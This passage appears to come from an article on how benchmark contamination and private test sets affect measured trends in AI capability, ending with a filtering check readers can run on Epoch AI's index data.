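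Newer models could still have an unfair advantage on new text. Their training data ends closer to July 2026, so it covers more recent events, software libraries and research terms. We expect this to help most with news, but the Qwen models didn't improve there, so it probably isn't the main explanation. It could matter more for code. New code also often copies old code that a later model is more likely to have been trained on.

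Predicting text well is also a different ability from solving problems. Tan and colleagues found a strong correlation between compression of technical text and MMLU scores (−0.88, negative because lower compression rates are better). But larger models do better on both, and size alone explains about 92% of the variation in compression. The correlation therefore doesn't show that compression can track progress between models of the same size. MMLU may also be contaminated, which makes it an awkward standard for judging a clean test. The method covers only base models, while most models in trend lines have gone through post-training.

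The July texts will age like any other public test. Tan and colleagues plan to collect new ones regularly, but rates measured on different months' texts may not be comparable. To extend the trend, they would have to rerun the old models on each new collection. This is feasible for open models, but developers often withdraw older commercial ones.

### Keeping questions secret

Some evaluators never publish their questions. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that the testing company Vals AI wrote its own tests for finance and law, and that Scale AI ranks models on private tests in languages, mathematics and coding. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 office-automation tasks. Epoch AI publishes records of many of its test runs, but visitors must solve a CAPTCHA to see them, so that web crawlers don't collect the questions.

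A private test can still leak through use, because a developer could keep the questions that evaluators send to its models and later train on them, or pay people to write answers. Evaluators run more models on the test as it ages, so this exposure can grow over time, as public exposure does. Evaluators could prevent it by running the models on their own machines, but developers rarely share their best models.

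Scores can leak information too. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a private test and releases the one with the highest score. If each score has an independent standard error of two points, that score will be almost four points too high on average, even if the developer never sees the questions. Limiting the number of submissions, or testing the released version on new questions, would reduce the effect.

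Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. FrontierMath's questions are mostly private, and 43% of the problems in its first three tiers turned out to have errors. Evaluators could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing part of a private test each year and comparing new models' scores on the published and hidden parts, as MMLU-CF's design allows.

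### A check that readers can run

Readers can test whether exposure has steepened an index by refitting it without the scores that exposure could have raised. Epoch AI's data is free to download, and the check requires only a filter:

1. For each test, find the date on which its questions or source material first became public.
2. Keep a score only if the model's training data ended before that date.
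3. Refit the index with the same equation and the same two reference models, and draw the trend over the same period.
4. Compare the slope with the slope from all the scores.

The first step matters for tests built from older material, such as SWE-bench Verified, because using the benchmark's release date would treat many exposed models as clean.

A reader who doesn't know a model's training cutoff can use its release date and allow a short grace period. Claude Fable 5.1 came out about three months after its stated cutoff, so a model like it could be released up to three months after a test without having been trained on it. A longer grace period risks including models that were trained on the test. Suppose true capability grows by 0.45 units a year, and inflation adds 0.1 units for every year a test has been public. If all the models are newer than the tests they took, the measured slope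 is 0.55. Keeping only models released within a year of each test still gives 0.55. Each score is less inflated, but linking the oldest model to the newest now takes more tests, and the small errors add up to the same total. Only models too old to have been trained on the tests can bring the slope down to 0.45.

The stricter filter will remove most of the data, which could change the slope by itself. Readers can check this by deleting the same number of scores at random and refitting many times. They can also estimate the uncertainty of the difference between the two slopes directly, by resampling the models and running both fits on each sample. The confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' slope is about 0.2 units wide, so comparing two separate intervals would easily miss an inflation of 0.1. Many of the newest models may drop out, because Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each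 model and few tests are newer than those models' cutoffs.

The filtered slope may also be too steep for reasons unrelated to exposure. It relies heavily on old models' scores on new tests, and Ho and colleagues suspect that scores near zero make new tests look harder than they are. The way some tests are built adds to the problem. Adversarial NLI, which is in Epoch AI's index, consists of questions people wrote to fool existing models, so those models do unusually badly on it and their successors appear to make a large jump.

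If the slope clearly falls after filtering, inflation is a likely cause, though it could come from practice on the test's type of task as well as from exposure to its items. An unchanged slope is harder to interpret, because an upward bias in the filtered fit could offset the drop from removing inflation.
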